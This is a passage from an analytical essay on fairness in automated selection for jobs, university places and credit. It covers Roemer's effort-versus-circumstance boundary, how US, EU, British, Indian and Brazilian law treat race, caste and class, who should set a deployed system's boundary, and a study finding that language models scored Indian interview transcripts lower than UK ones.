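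More direct evidence would come from asking people in many countries about the features that selection models use. The experiment on arrest and income histories did something like this, but only with American graduates. *Attitudes to inequality* considers which facts about a person should affect their fair share when measuring unfair income. It expects most people to agree that age, sex and immigration status should make no difference, and that hours worked should count if people are free to choose them. It expects disagreement about education, because some meritocrats would count all of its effect on earnings as fair, while others would exclude the part that comes from having educated parents. These are economists' expectations, not survey results, but the disagreement about education involves the same question the university faced when deciding whether to list parental education.

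Almås and colleagues suggest calculating unfairness under every boundary that people seriously defend, to see whether the answer changes. They report that unfairness in Norway rose between 1986 and 2005 whichever boundary they used. A selector could run the same check on its decisions, though few decisions may stay the same under every boundary. Among the eight university applicants, only the one who scored 90 gets a place under all four lists of circumstances, and the other three places depend on which list is used.

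Public opinion won't always settle those cases, even for a selector who thinks it should. The meritocratic view was the most common in both the United States and Norway, but less than half the public held it in each country.

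## Where different legal systems draw the line

The accounting firm has to obey the law of the country where it hires, whatever the public thinks of an allowance for background. Suppose it stops ranking applicants by raw score and instead makes offers to those with the highest percentiles within their type. In one version of this scheme the types are racial groups, and in the other they depend on whether applicants' parents have degrees.

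In the United States, firms may not compare job applicants within racial groups, but comparing them within groups based on their parents' education is probably lawful, depending on why the firm adopted the practice. European employers may favor an applicant because of race only in narrow circumstances. In India and Brazil, public universities must compare applicants within groups that the law defines partly by caste or race.

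### The American ban on within-group scores

In the 1980s, American state employment offices gave jobseekers the General Aptitude Test Battery, and many offices converted each result to a percentile among black, Hispanic or other test takers. Employers then received the same score for a black applicant at the 70th percentile of the black group and a white applicant at the 70th percentile of the "other" group, even if their raw scores differed.

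This was Roemer's within-type rank with race as the only circumstance, but it could be defended without appealing to what applicants deserved. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences found in 1989 that the test predicted job performance only modestly. As a result, the test wrongly turned away a larger share of good black workers than of good white ones, and the committee recommended that some adjustment continue.

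Congress banned the practice two years later by amending Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. Employers may not change an applicant's score on a job test, give her a different pass mark or otherwise alter her result because of her race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Parents' education, schools and income are not on that list, so the firm's second version falls outside the ban. The firm might argue that a score computed from CVs isn't a test, but that wouldn't make the racial version legal, because Title VII also forbids *disparate treatment*, or treating someone worse because of one of the listed traits.

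One federal appeals court has accepted something like a within-type rank for push-ups. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a man had failed an FBI fitness test because he did 29 push-ups, when the test required 30 from men and 14 from women. The court held that the FBI could set different numbers if they demanded the same level of fitness from each sex. Roemer would say much the same about study hours. But the court relied on physical differences between men and women, and a judge seems very unlikely to apply this reasoning to an arithmetic test.

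The ban also rules out one way of satisfying the machine-learning criterion called equal opportunity. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues imagine a bank that applies a single cut-off to ten applicants from each of two groups. The bank lends to about 71 percent of those who would repay in one group and 50 percent in the other. A lower cut-off for the second group would close the gap, but an employer who did this with job applicants would violate Title VII. Fu and colleagues argue that changing the law could backfire. In their model, a firm that has to equalize these rates profits less from accurate predictions, so it spends less on them and may raise the cut-off for everybody. They derive this from assumptions about a profit-maximising firm rather than from data on real firms.

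### Disparate impact and business necessity

An American employer can also break the law while treating everyone alike. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded black applicants more often than white ones, and neither had much to do with the work. The Supreme Court held that the law covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". It also noted that black people in North Carolina had long received a worse education in segregated schools.

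Congress wrote this rule, called *disparate impact*, into Title VII in 1991. Suppose the firm's raw score leads to offers for 50 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of black applicants. The second rate is 60 percent of the first, and federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat anything under 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact. The firm must then show that its score is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", perhaps by proving that high scorers do better work. Even if it succeeds, the rejected applicants can win if they propose an equally effective method with a smaller gap and the firm refuses to use it. Ranking applicants against others whose parents have the same level of education might be such a method, provided the recruits turned out to be as good.

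Claimants must normally identify the particular practice that causes the gap. The statute makes an exception for selection processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis, which could help people rejected by a model with hundreds of features.

Business necessity works roughly like a resolving variable, because it excuses an effect of race that passes through something the job requires. The defence depends on what the job requires rather than what the worker deserves, so the company in *Griggs* would have had a defence if it had shown that its staff needed algebra, even against people whose segregated schools had never taught it.

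The federal government now reads the rule much more narrowly. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to take account of race. It treats disparate impact only as a way to detect likely *intentional* discrimination. Under this reading, aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks count as job-related unless they have no plausible connection with the job. Claimants must also prove that the practice, not some outside factor, caused the gap.

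The court in *Griggs* wrote that employers don't provide equality of opportunity by offering milk to the fable's stork and fox in a vessel that only one of them can use. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the host in the fable *wanted* the other animal to go without. But the stork would go just as hungry if the host simply hadn't thought about beaks, and the court was concerned with the effect on the stork.

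The DOJ opinion doesn't change the statute, and private claimants can still sue, as the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes. But the EEOC no longer brings disparate impact claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines.

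The opinion matters for the firm's second version because the Office of Legal Counsel holds that a race-neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Two firms could rank applicants the same way within groups defined by parental education, and the one that did so to reward effort would be legally safer than the one that did so to hire more black accountants.

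A firm facing a disparate-impact claim is in an awkward position, because the claimants want it to change its method to shrink a racial gap, and making the change for that reason may itself be discriminatory. New Haven faced this problem when it discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who passed, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

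### Admissions and credit in the United States

In 2023 the US Supreme Court largely ended the use of race in university admissions when it ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, but a benefit for overcoming discrimination "must be tied to that student's courage and determination".

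This is close to Roemer's view. The applicant may get credit for what she did about her circumstances, but not for the circumstances themselves. Roemer would object that nobody can tell how much determination she showed without knowing how people in her position usually fare, and the court forbids formally comparing her with other black applicants.

Ranking pupils within schools or neighbourhoods is lawful for now, but the Supreme Court's next ruling could make it riskier. The parents challenging Montgomery County's lottery say the district adopted it to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. As *Can Public Schools Try to Boost Diversity?* (Walsh, 2026) explains, the legal question is whether the parents must show that Asian Americans' share of places fell below their share of applicants to prove intentional discrimination.

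Suppose a group makes up 30 percent of applicants, and a new rule cuts its share of places from 50 to 40 percent. Two federal appeals courts would dismiss a discrimination claim because 40 is more than 30, while two others would let it continue. The trial judge in the Montgomery case noted that Asian Americans' share of admissions exceeded their share of applicants, according to AframNews' *Supreme Court Takes Up Race-Neutral School Admissions Case*. The Supreme Court will probably rule by the end of June 2027.

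Ranking applicants within their type, instead of by raw score, reduces the number of places that go to any group concentrated in strong schools, though that group's share of places may still exceed its share of applicants. If the parents win, more such schemes could face a trial over their designers' motives.

A rule issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in April 2026 protects lenders from some discrimination claims but also limits how they can help disadvantaged borrowers. The rule, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact, the basis for claims over unequal results. It also restricts *special purpose credit programs*, through which banks lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Banks may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to define who these programs serve.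 The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the rule contradicts 50 years of legal authority, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether the courts will accept it.

### The European Union

European law calls its version of disparate impact *indirect discrimination*. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way of pursuing a legitimate aim, a defence known as objective justification. Directives apply this test to race and sex and, in employment, to religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. A rule isn't necessary if a less harmful one would work as well, so European employers have to show more than the Office of Legal Counsel would require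 of American employers.

The firm's racial version would probably fail under EU law. The leading cases on *positive action*, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group, concern women. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions based on a man's individual circumstances. But in *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to adequately qualified women ahead of better qualified men.

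Within-type ranking has the same effect as the Swedish rule whenever it moves someone ahead of a person with a higher raw score. The firm could reply that its percentiles measure qualification better than raw scores do. That argument would be much stronger if the firm could show that the percentiles also predicted better work.

Ranking people by their parents' education faces fewer legal obstacles. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on social origin and property, among other grounds. But the Charter applies mainly to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law, and the EU's employment directives cover neither ground.

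The French Labour Code protects people from discrimination because of where they live or because they are visibly in a weak economic position, and it separately permits measures to help both groups. A French firm would break the law if it marked applicants down for living in a poor suburb, but probably not if it offered them extra interviews.

A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit bars lenders from discriminating on any of the Charter's grounds, though they may offer different terms for objective reasons. Member states are due to apply it from 20 November 2026. A bank could then have to explain why a borrower's property matters. Most banks could do so easily, since people with savings are less likely to default after losing a job.

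The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that select people for jobs or courses, or assess their creditworthiness, as high-risk. Developers' duties will include checking their data for bias, keeping records and making human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. The Act doesn't specify what counts as effort, so a developer could comply whether it treated parents' education as a circumstance or ignored it.

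A rejected applicant may also struggle to prove how a model disadvantaged her. In *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (2022), Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua describe an American dispute over DNA-matching software. Experts estimated that tracing how the program reached its results could take up to eight and a half years, so the court relied on general expert opinion about the program. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that experts in discrimination cases should draw a causal diagram and separate the mediators that justify a difference from those that are only proxies. Experts can help with the diagram, but a judge would still have to decide whether a mediator justifies a difference, because that is partly a legal question.

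### Great Britain

The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Scotland and Wales, keeps the European approach to indirect discrimination. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a test they had to pass to be eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40 percent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put the group at a disadvantage, but didn't have to explain why it did. The employer then had to justify the test. The court added that the reason for a disadvantage need not be unlawful or within the employer's control.

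In Britain, an employer choosing between equally qualified candidates may use race to break the tie in favor of someone from an underrepresented or disadvantaged group, but may not do so as a blanket policy. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates who passed its selection process as equally qualified and then preferred some of them for their protected characteristics. The tribunal didn't accept that all 127 were equally qualified. A firm that set a low standard and then selected by race would run the same risk. A firm that drew lots among everyone who met the standard, as Arif Khan and colleagues suggest, would not be preferring anyone for their race.

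Social class is not a protected characteristic in Britain, so the accounting firm can rank applicants against others whose parents have the same level of education. Ruth would have no claim if Tom moved ahead of her, unless the method put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The lack of protection also means the firm could turn Tom down for sounding working class.

The first section of the Equality Act does deal with class, though only for public bodies. When making strategic decisions, they must consider how to reduce unequal outcomes that result from socio-economic disadvantage. Scotland has applied this duty since 2018 and Wales since 2021. Conservative-led governments did not bring it into force in England, and Labour promised at the 2024 election to do so. Even where it applies, the duty gives people like Tom no right to damages.

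### India's reserved places

India's constitution lets the state reserve places for groups it considers disadvantaged. A central university with 1,000 places sets aside 150 for Scheduled Castes (mainly groups that other Hindus once treated as untouchable), 75 for Scheduled Tribes, 270 for Other Backward Classes and 100 for an economically weaker section. The remaining 405 are open to everyone. Within each category, the university admits the applicants with the highest marks, so applicants compete with others of the same legally defined type. Members of reserved groups who score well enough can take open places instead.

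Roemer would give each type places in proportion to its size, but India doesn't. The Mandal Commission, whose 1980 report led to the quota for backward classes, estimated that they made up 52 percent of the population. It recommended reserving only 27 percent of places for them because the Supreme Court had limited reservations to about half of all places.

In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), India's Supreme Court upheld the 27 percent quota but ordered the government to exclude a "creamy layer" of better-off families. This layer includes, for example, the children of senior officials and families with an income above 800,000 rupees a year (roughly $9,000). The income limit, set in 2017, doesn't count salaries or farm income. A factory owner's son therefore can't compete with a labourer's daughter for reserved places, but a well-paid employee's son may still be able to.

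The exclusion does not apply to Scheduled Castes. In 2024 the court allowed states to divide Scheduled Castes into smaller groups for reservation. Four of the seven judges also favoured excluding the castes' better-off members. In Roemer's terms, the judges were debating how finely to divide a type.

The category for the economically weaker section dates from 2019. It covers families below the same income figure who belong to none of the other reserved groups, subject to limits on land and housing. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2022 by three votes to two. The dissenting judges objected that it shut out poor members of the lower castes, who make up a large part of India's poor. The majority accepted that these people already had reserved places. They do, but a poor applicant from a Scheduled Caste still has to compete for those places with the children of rich families from the same castes.

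The court has also questioned whether raw marks measure merit. When it upheld quotas for backward classes in medical colleges earlier in 2022, it reasoned that exam results also reflect a family's money, schooling and connections.

India's reservation system applies to public employers and many colleges, but not to private firms. The country also has no general law against discrimination in private hiring, so an accounting firm there could probably rank applicants within each caste or ignore caste.

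### Brazil's combined types

Brazil comes closer to Roemer's method because it combines several circumstances. A 2012 law, revised in 2023, requires federal universities to reserve half the places on each course for applicants who did all their secondary schooling in public schools. Half of those reserved places go to applicants from households with an income per person of no more than one minimum wage. Within each half of the reserved places, universities set aside places for black, mixed-race, indigenous, disabled and *quilombola* applicants (members of communities founded by people escaping slavery), in proportion to their share of the state's population.

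Suppose a course has 400 places and the listed racial groups make up 60 percent of the state's population. The university reserves 200 places for public-school applicants. Of those, 100 are for applicants on low incomes, and 60 of that 100 are for those from the listed racial groups. Everyone competes for the open places first, and the quotas apply only to those who don't get one.

Brazil doesn't allocate places to its types in proportion to the population either, since more than four fifths of secondary pupils attend public schools and the law reserves only half the places for them. Public schooling is also a rough measure of disadvantage, because a few public schools are highly selective and get excellent results, though the income condition partly corrects for this.

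Brazil's Supreme Court unanimously upheld racial quotas at the University of Brasília in 2012. To prevent fraud, many universities and public employers now use panels that look at candidates and decide whether other people would see them as black. Although Anderson would probably find the panels intrusive, they fit the purpose of the quota. A candidate with one black great-grandparent did not choose her ancestry, but if strangers take her for white, she is unlikely to have faced the same discrimination as someone they see as black.

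Private firms have more freedom to adopt affirmative action in Brazil than in the United States. Brazil's Racial Equality Statute of 2010 encourages companies to do so. When the retailer Magazine Luiza opened a trainee programme to black applicants only, a labour court rejected the claim that the programme was discriminatory.

### What each system protects

In the table, "protected" means that an employer generally may not hold the trait against someone, and "usable" means that a selector may take it into account to compensate for disadvantage. "Unregulated" means that an employer may use it either way. The entries concern hiring unless they mention universities, and they simplify the law a good deal.

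| Trait | United States | European Union | Great Britain | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Protected, not usable | Protected, narrowly usable | Protected, usable to break ties | Protected against the state | Protected, usable |
| Caste | Federal law unclear | Not named, may count as ethnic origin | Not named, may count as ethnic origin | Protected against the state, usable | Not named |
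| Class | Unregulated | Mostly left to member states | Unregulated | Usable for listed backward classes | Usable by universities, through public schooling |
| Disability | Protected, usable | Protected, usable | Protected, usable | Protected, usable | Protected, usable |
| Age | Protected from 40, usable for older workers | Protected, with exceptions | Protected, with exceptions | Largely unregulated | Protected |
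| Family income | Unregulated | Mostly left to member states | Unregulated | Usable | Usable by universities |

### Lack of choice or past subordination?

If these laws followed the control test, they would protect traits that people can't help having. Four justices of the US Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), writing that sex is an accident of birth and that legal burdens should bear some relation to individual responsibility.

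Yet two months earlier, in *San Antonio v. Rodriguez*, the same court had declined to give special protection to people in poor school districts. One Texas district had $356 to spend on each pupil and a richer one nearby had $594, though children don't choose which district they live in. One reason the court gave was that residents of poor districts had not suffered the kind of deliberate unequal treatment that would justify special protection.

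Ability, like race, is a trait that people don't choose, but Title VII expressly lets employers use professionally developed ability tests, as long as the tests aren't designed, intended or used to discriminate. An applicant who was born slow at arithmetic has no claim on that basis.

Religion is the opposite case, since people can and do change it, but all five systems protect it. American employers must also accommodate religious practice unless the burden would be substantial for their business, as the Supreme Court held in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not work on Sundays. Neither the control test nor the identification test explains this rule.

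The legal scholar Owen Fiss offered a better explanation in 1976. He argued that the law should stop society from keeping particular groups in an inferior position, a view now known as *anti-subordination*. Race, caste and religion belong together because people have used all of them to exclude others, while hardly anyone has used eye colour that way. His view also explains laws that protect only one side. In the United States and Britain, people without disabilities can't complain that an employer favoured a disabled person, and American workers in their forties can't complain when an employer favours those in their fifties.

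American law on race fits this explanation less well. In *Ames v. Ohio* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need no stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a Title VII claim. That fits the rival view, called *anti-classification*, that nobody should sort people by race or sex, whichever group benefits. India's category for the economically weaker section fits neither view well, because it is based on poverty but excludes the groups that Indian law regards as historically disadvantaged.

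Some exceptions do reflect judgments about responsibility, similar to Cohen's distinction between choice and luck. Under British regulations, addiction to alcohol or nicotine is not a disability unless it began with medically prescribed drugs, so two people with the same addiction can have different rights because of how they acquired it. Title VII protects employers from disparate-impact claims over a ban on hiring people who "currently and knowingly" use illegal drugs.

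They are exceptions, though, and a firm shouldn't assume that the law protects the same traits for which applicants deserve an allowance. A British firm that copied its list of circumstances from the Equality Act would include religion, which an applicant may have adopted last year, but would leave out the lack of advanced mathematics at Tom's school.

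## Who should set the boundary for a deployed system

The law decides only some of what counts as circumstance, and for most systems nobody deliberately decides the rest. Suppose the accounting firm buys its scoring tool from a software company. In the software company's records, people with long gaps between jobs got slightly worse appraisals, so its engineers keep gap length as a feature to make the predictions more accurate. The firm's personnel manager sets the threshold at 0.7 because that produces about as many interviews as her staff can handle. A woman who spent two years out of work nursing her father scores 0.68, so the firm rejects her. The two companies have in effect held her responsible for the gap, though neither the engineers nor the manager considered whether they should.

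*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 75 percent of American employers, 58 percent of British ones and 54 percent of German ones used recruitment software, often to filter and rank candidates. It also cites a 2020 review of commercial hiring tools, which found that vendors often defined bias vaguely and offered no evidence of having reduced it. Vendors may also be unable to tell buyers where a product draws the line between effort and circumstance.

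### A list that each society writes for itself

Roemer thinks each society should decide where the boundary between effort and circumstance lies. He called his original theory pragmatic because its planner has no moral theory of responsibility and adopts the one held by the society she works for. In a 1995 essay for Boston Review, he expected the United States to count fewer things as circumstances than Sweden would.

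On this view, an elected legislature is the obvious body to write the list. Voters can remove it, and its rules also bind a firm's rivals, so a fair employer needn't fear that they will undercut it. In New York City, for example, Arif Khan and colleagues note that employers must generally ignore applicants' credit histories. Elected councillors there have ruled out a feature that might improve a model's predictions.

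Roemer expects lists of circumstances to change as evidence comes in. In his essay, a society decides whose lung cancer treatment to pay for by comparing each smoker with others of the same type, meaning people who share the listed circumstances. A professor who smoked for 8 years and a steelworker who smoked for 30 have equal claims if each is at the median for their type. After news emerged that cigarette makers knew nicotine was addictive and added more of it, Roemer concluded that susceptibility to nicotine should also go on the list if doctors could measure it.

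A legislature can't keep up with a product that uses hundreds of features. New York's councillors knew about credit checks because employers openly asked for them. They are much less likely to hear about a model that has learned to mark people down for gaps in their CVs.

### When the majority gains by calling it a choice

A more serious problem is that voters may benefit from a short list of circumstances. Suppose 70 percent of them went to strong schools, and they decide that schooling is a matter of responsibility because families can always move. Among the eight university applicants, taking schools off the list cuts the share of variance attributed to circumstances from 86 percent to 31 percent. Opportunity then appears much more equal by the official measure, even though no school has improved.

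These voters may be sincere, since succeeding seems to make people believe that success depends on effort, but their sincerity doesn't help pupils at weak schools.

Roemer's criticism of Dworkin reveals a weakness in his own theory. He imagines a boy from a poor home without books who grows up caring little about education and regards that attitude as part of who he is. As Roemer reads him, Dworkin would say nobody owes the boy compensation for the low income that follows. Roemer would compensate him, because he thinks society, not the boy, should decide what was beyond the boy's control. But a society that thinks poor children should know better will also give him nothing, and by Roemer's definition it will have treated him fairly.

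Roemer could reply that his theory is a tool for carrying out a society's views, and that anyone who dislikes those views can argue against them. He thinks his vocabulary helps people do that. In the American debate on affirmative action, Roemer says, some critics rejected equality of opportunity and wanted places to go to the applicants with the highest predicted merit. Others disputed only which circumstance should count, and said it should be socio-economic disadvantage instead of race. Universities have mostly responded to the second group. Roemer's theory doesn't settle whether they corrected a mistake or dropped a circumstance that the majority found inconvenient.

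He also requires a causal account of how circumstances affect outcomes, which would make it harder for a majority to claim that schools make no difference. This requirement would be less likely to persuade people who accept that schools matter but still judge everyone by what they actually did, like some of Andre's participants.

A constitution can restrain the majority by forbidding the state to hold certain traits, such as race or religion, against anyone. The democratic argument for this is that if majorities have authority because voting treats citizens as equals, they can't use that authority to treat some citizens as inferiors. But constitutional rights mostly protect groups whose mistreatment is already well known, and pupils whose school taught no advanced mathematics are unlikely ever to be such a group.

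Another restraint, which draws on Rawls's later work, is to require *public reasons*, which citizens can weigh whatever their religion or philosophy. "Families can move to a better district" qualifies, and an opponent can test it by looking up the rents. "Our children would lose places" doesn't qualify, because it appeals only to one side's interest. An opponent can also demand that voters who hold a 15-year-old responsible for her marks hold their own son responsible when he fails and wants to resit at public expense.

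A requirement to give reasons is weak by itself, because a determined majority can always find one. It works better alongside rights that protect a short list of traits from removal by any vote, with a duty to explain why any other trait was left off.

### Courts, employers, experts and applicants

Other bodies could draw the boundary instead, or fill in what legislation leaves open.

| Who decides | Legitimacy | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Protection of minorities |
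|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters can remove it | Little about particular models | The majority may gain | Weak without fixed rights |
| Courts and regulators | Comes from the laws they apply | Can demand a vendor's records | Little financial stake | Strong for groups the law names |
| Employer | Responsible for its own hiring, but unelected | Best on what the job requires | Pays for any allowance | Depends on goodwill |
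| Experts with stakeholders | Depends who chose them | Good on causes | The firm may be paying them | Depends who gets a seat |
| People judged | They live with the result | Know their own histories | Each gains from a favourable list | Others may outvote them |

The best argument for courts is that a single claimant can win without majority support. But judges hear only the disputes that reach them, and they rule on what the law forbids, which often has little to do with what applicants deserve. Regulators can examine a whole market, though a new government may reverse their policy, as happened in the American retreat from disparate impact.

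An employer knows the work and can correct a bad rule within a week, but it also saves money whenever it classifies a disadvantage as the applicant's own doing. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) asked MBA students at an Ivy League university to divide real earnings between other people. The students left much more inequality than the average American does, whether the inequality came from luck or merit, and were far more reluctant to redistribute when doing so was costly. Students may change their minds once they manage people, but a firm run by MBA graduates could easily choose a shorter list of circumstances than the public would.

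Heidari and colleagues leave the boundary to "domain experts and stake-holders". Experts can estimate how much a weak school lowers its pupils' marks, but that doesn't qualify them to say whether a pupil should have made up the difference. Stakeholders can address that question, but a firm that consults its clients and partners will get a different answer from one that consults people it has rejected.

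Applicants know things that nobody else does, such as the night shifts Tom left off his CV. They also have an interest in the result, but the firm could reduce this problem by recruiting a panel from last year's applicants, both successful and unsuccessful, who have nothing to gain from this year's decisions.

No single body does well on all four tests, so it makes sense to divide the work. The legislature can set a minimum list, and a panel that includes past applicants can propose additions. The employer can supply evidence about the job, and a court or regulator can hear complaints.

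### Ways of asking people

A survey is the cheapest way to consult people. In 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and co-authors asked 576 people about the features of a tool that predicts reoffending. Participants judged each feature on eight properties, including its relevance, its reliability and whether people had chosen it. The researchers could predict from these answers, with over 85 percent accuracy, whether a participant would consider the feature fair to use. Participants often disagreed with each other, but a firm can use this method to learn whether they disagree about the facts or about which facts matter.

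A citizens' jury takes longer and gives people time to learn. In 2019, two English juries of 18 people each met for five days to discuss how far AI systems should explain their decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in medical cases, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the other cases, which included recruitment. Ordinary people can evidently handle such questions and give different answers for different uses, though nobody asked these jurors what applicants are responsible for.

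NICE, which recommends treatments for the English health service, asked a public panel whether to consider patients' responsibility for their illnesses. The panel, called the Citizens Council, advised it not to, partly because it is often impossible to tell whether patients brought an illness on themselves. NICE's published policy followed this advice, except that NICE could consider behaviour that would make a treatment less effective. An employer could similarly ignore why someone lacks a skill but still consider whether she can do the work.

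In participatory design, the people affected help write the rule. Min Kyung Lee and co-authors worked with a service that delivers donated food. Its donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a small model of their own priorities, and the models' votes were used to decide where donations should go. Lee and her co-authors reported that this improved both food distribution and people's sense that the procedure was fair. Those participants dealt with the service regularly, whereas most job applicants deal with a firm once and have little reason to spend hours helping to design its algorithm.

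Whoever draws the boundary can publish it with reasons and let people appeal. Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed rules of this kind for rationing health care, and added that somebody must enforce them. Suppose the accounting firm announces that it counts employment gaps of over a year against applicants because skills go out of date. The woman who nursed her father could challenge the rule by showing that carers catch up within a month. If she wins, the firm changes the rule for everyone, and nobody has to judge whether she was right to stay at home.

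The effect of a rule depends on how it is enforced. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, but largely lets them decide whether their tools are covered. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18.

### Publishing the boundary before the decisions

A firm that publishes its reasons only after a complaint can pick whichever ones suit it. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes requiring a bank to publish a causal diagram before it uses a model, with each path from a protected attribute marked as allowed or disallowed. The bank would then keep a signed record of every decision, linked to that version of the diagram, so that an auditor could detect later changes.

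The auditor would also calculate a *causal harm rate*, the share of applicants whose decision would change if a trait such as their sex were different along the disallowed paths only. A rate above 0.05 counts as a failure. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the idea on 10,000 invented loan applicants modelled on Palestinian banking statistics.

| Simulated lending | Men approved | Women approved | Causal harm rate |
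|---|---|---|---|
| Sex matters only through debt and credit score, both allowed | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.000 |
| Direct penalty for women | 45.0% | 16.3% | 0.430 |
| Same penalty, but the diagram leaves out the direct path | 45.0% | 16.3% | 0.012 |

The first bank passes because it has declared both paths acceptable. Under counterfactual fairness, where no path is acceptable, the same lending scores 0.06, just over the limit. Whether the gap of 6.6 percentage points between men and women passes therefore depends on what the bank has declared.

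In the last row, the bank discriminates as much as before but passes because its diagram is wrong. An institution that draws its own diagram has a reason to leave things out, so someone else needs to check it. The signed records don't solve this problem, because they help only if the bank was honest when it made them.

Kareem and Çeliktaş had two experts label the paths independently. Their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows belonged in the diagram and 0.74 on which were acceptable, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers settled the remaining disagreements by consulting supervisory guidance and earlier academic work, and no borrower took part in either step.

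One of their tests is also odd. They penalised applicants over 55, called this proxy discrimination by sex and reported a harm rate of 0.386. But sex has no effect on age in their equations, so changing a woman's sex could not have taken her out of the penalised group. The proposal's most useful part, making institutions commit themselves in advance, doesn't depend on that result.

### One product in several countries

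Suppose the firm uses the same hiring tool in Mumbai, London and New York, with a threshold of 70 in each office. The tool can add 8 points for attending a weak school. Asha went to a weak school in northern India, has a raw score of 66 and applies to all three offices.

| Arrangement | Mumbai | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single boundary, with the allowance | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Local settings | 74 | 66 | 66 |
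| Common minimum with local choice | 74 | 74 | 66 |

Under a single boundary, Asha gets the same answer everywhere and has to understand only one set of rules. But somebody at the vendor's headquarters probably chose those rules, and people in the other countries had no say. If headquarters had decided against the allowance, all three offices would have rejected her.

Local settings come closest to Roemer's view. In this example, the Mumbai office makes an allowance for schooling and the New York office doesn't believe in one. The London office supports the allowance, but its database contains only British schools, so Asha doesn't receive it. Roemer writes as though people grow up and compete in one society, but Asha belongs to two. A sensible solution would be for the country where she wants to work to decide whether schooling counts, and for the tool to compare her with pupils in the country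 where she went to school.

It is also hard to know which setting to use in each country. Lu (2024) found that Americans strongly disliked inequality that came from parents' transfers of wealth, while Chinese participants disliked it only mildly. If people think about tutoring as they do about money, and the firm opened a Shanghai office and followed public opinion, it might treat Ruth's private tutor as a circumstance in New York but give it little weight in Shanghai.

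Setting the boundary by region would be worse. According to NHH's *Inequality acceptance in China*, Chinese people's views of fairness resemble those of Americans more than those of Germans, so a "Western" setting would group the wrong countries together. In the same study, Chinese participants objected far less to inequality from talent or hard work than to inequality from luck. In the 60-country experiment, by contrast, the source of inequality made little difference to Chinese participants, so a vendor could choose opposite settings for China depending on which study it relied on.

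A common minimum with local choice avoids the worst of both arrangements. The vendor could require every office to disregard race, sex and caste, to treat foreign schooling like local schooling, and to publish whatever else it counts. Asha would get her allowance in London. The New York office would still reject her, but she could find out why before applying. The minimum would also protect her from a model that had learned to associate surnames with caste, a link that an office outside India might never think to check for.

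### What language models bring with them

The tool may apply a view of merit that no office chose if it uses a language model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that training mainly on English text can push models towards the values of rich Western societies, perhaps even when they work in other languages.

Rao and colleagues looked for such a tendency in hiring. They removed names and places from transcripts of interviews with 99 Indian and 95 UK-based job seekers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, both since superseded, score them. Median scores on hireability, positive impression and storytelling were between 2 and 2.75 out of 5 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the UK ones. Adjusting for sentence length, readability, vocabulary and confident wording still left a gap of 0.44 points in hireability and 0.83 in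 storytelling.

But the two groups differed in more than culture. The Indians were all students aged 18 to 23. The other group were all native English speakers, and half of them were 30 or older and so probably had more experience to talk about. When Rao and colleagues instead changed the names on Indian transcripts to suggest a different caste, region or sex, they found no reliable effect on GPT-4o's scores.

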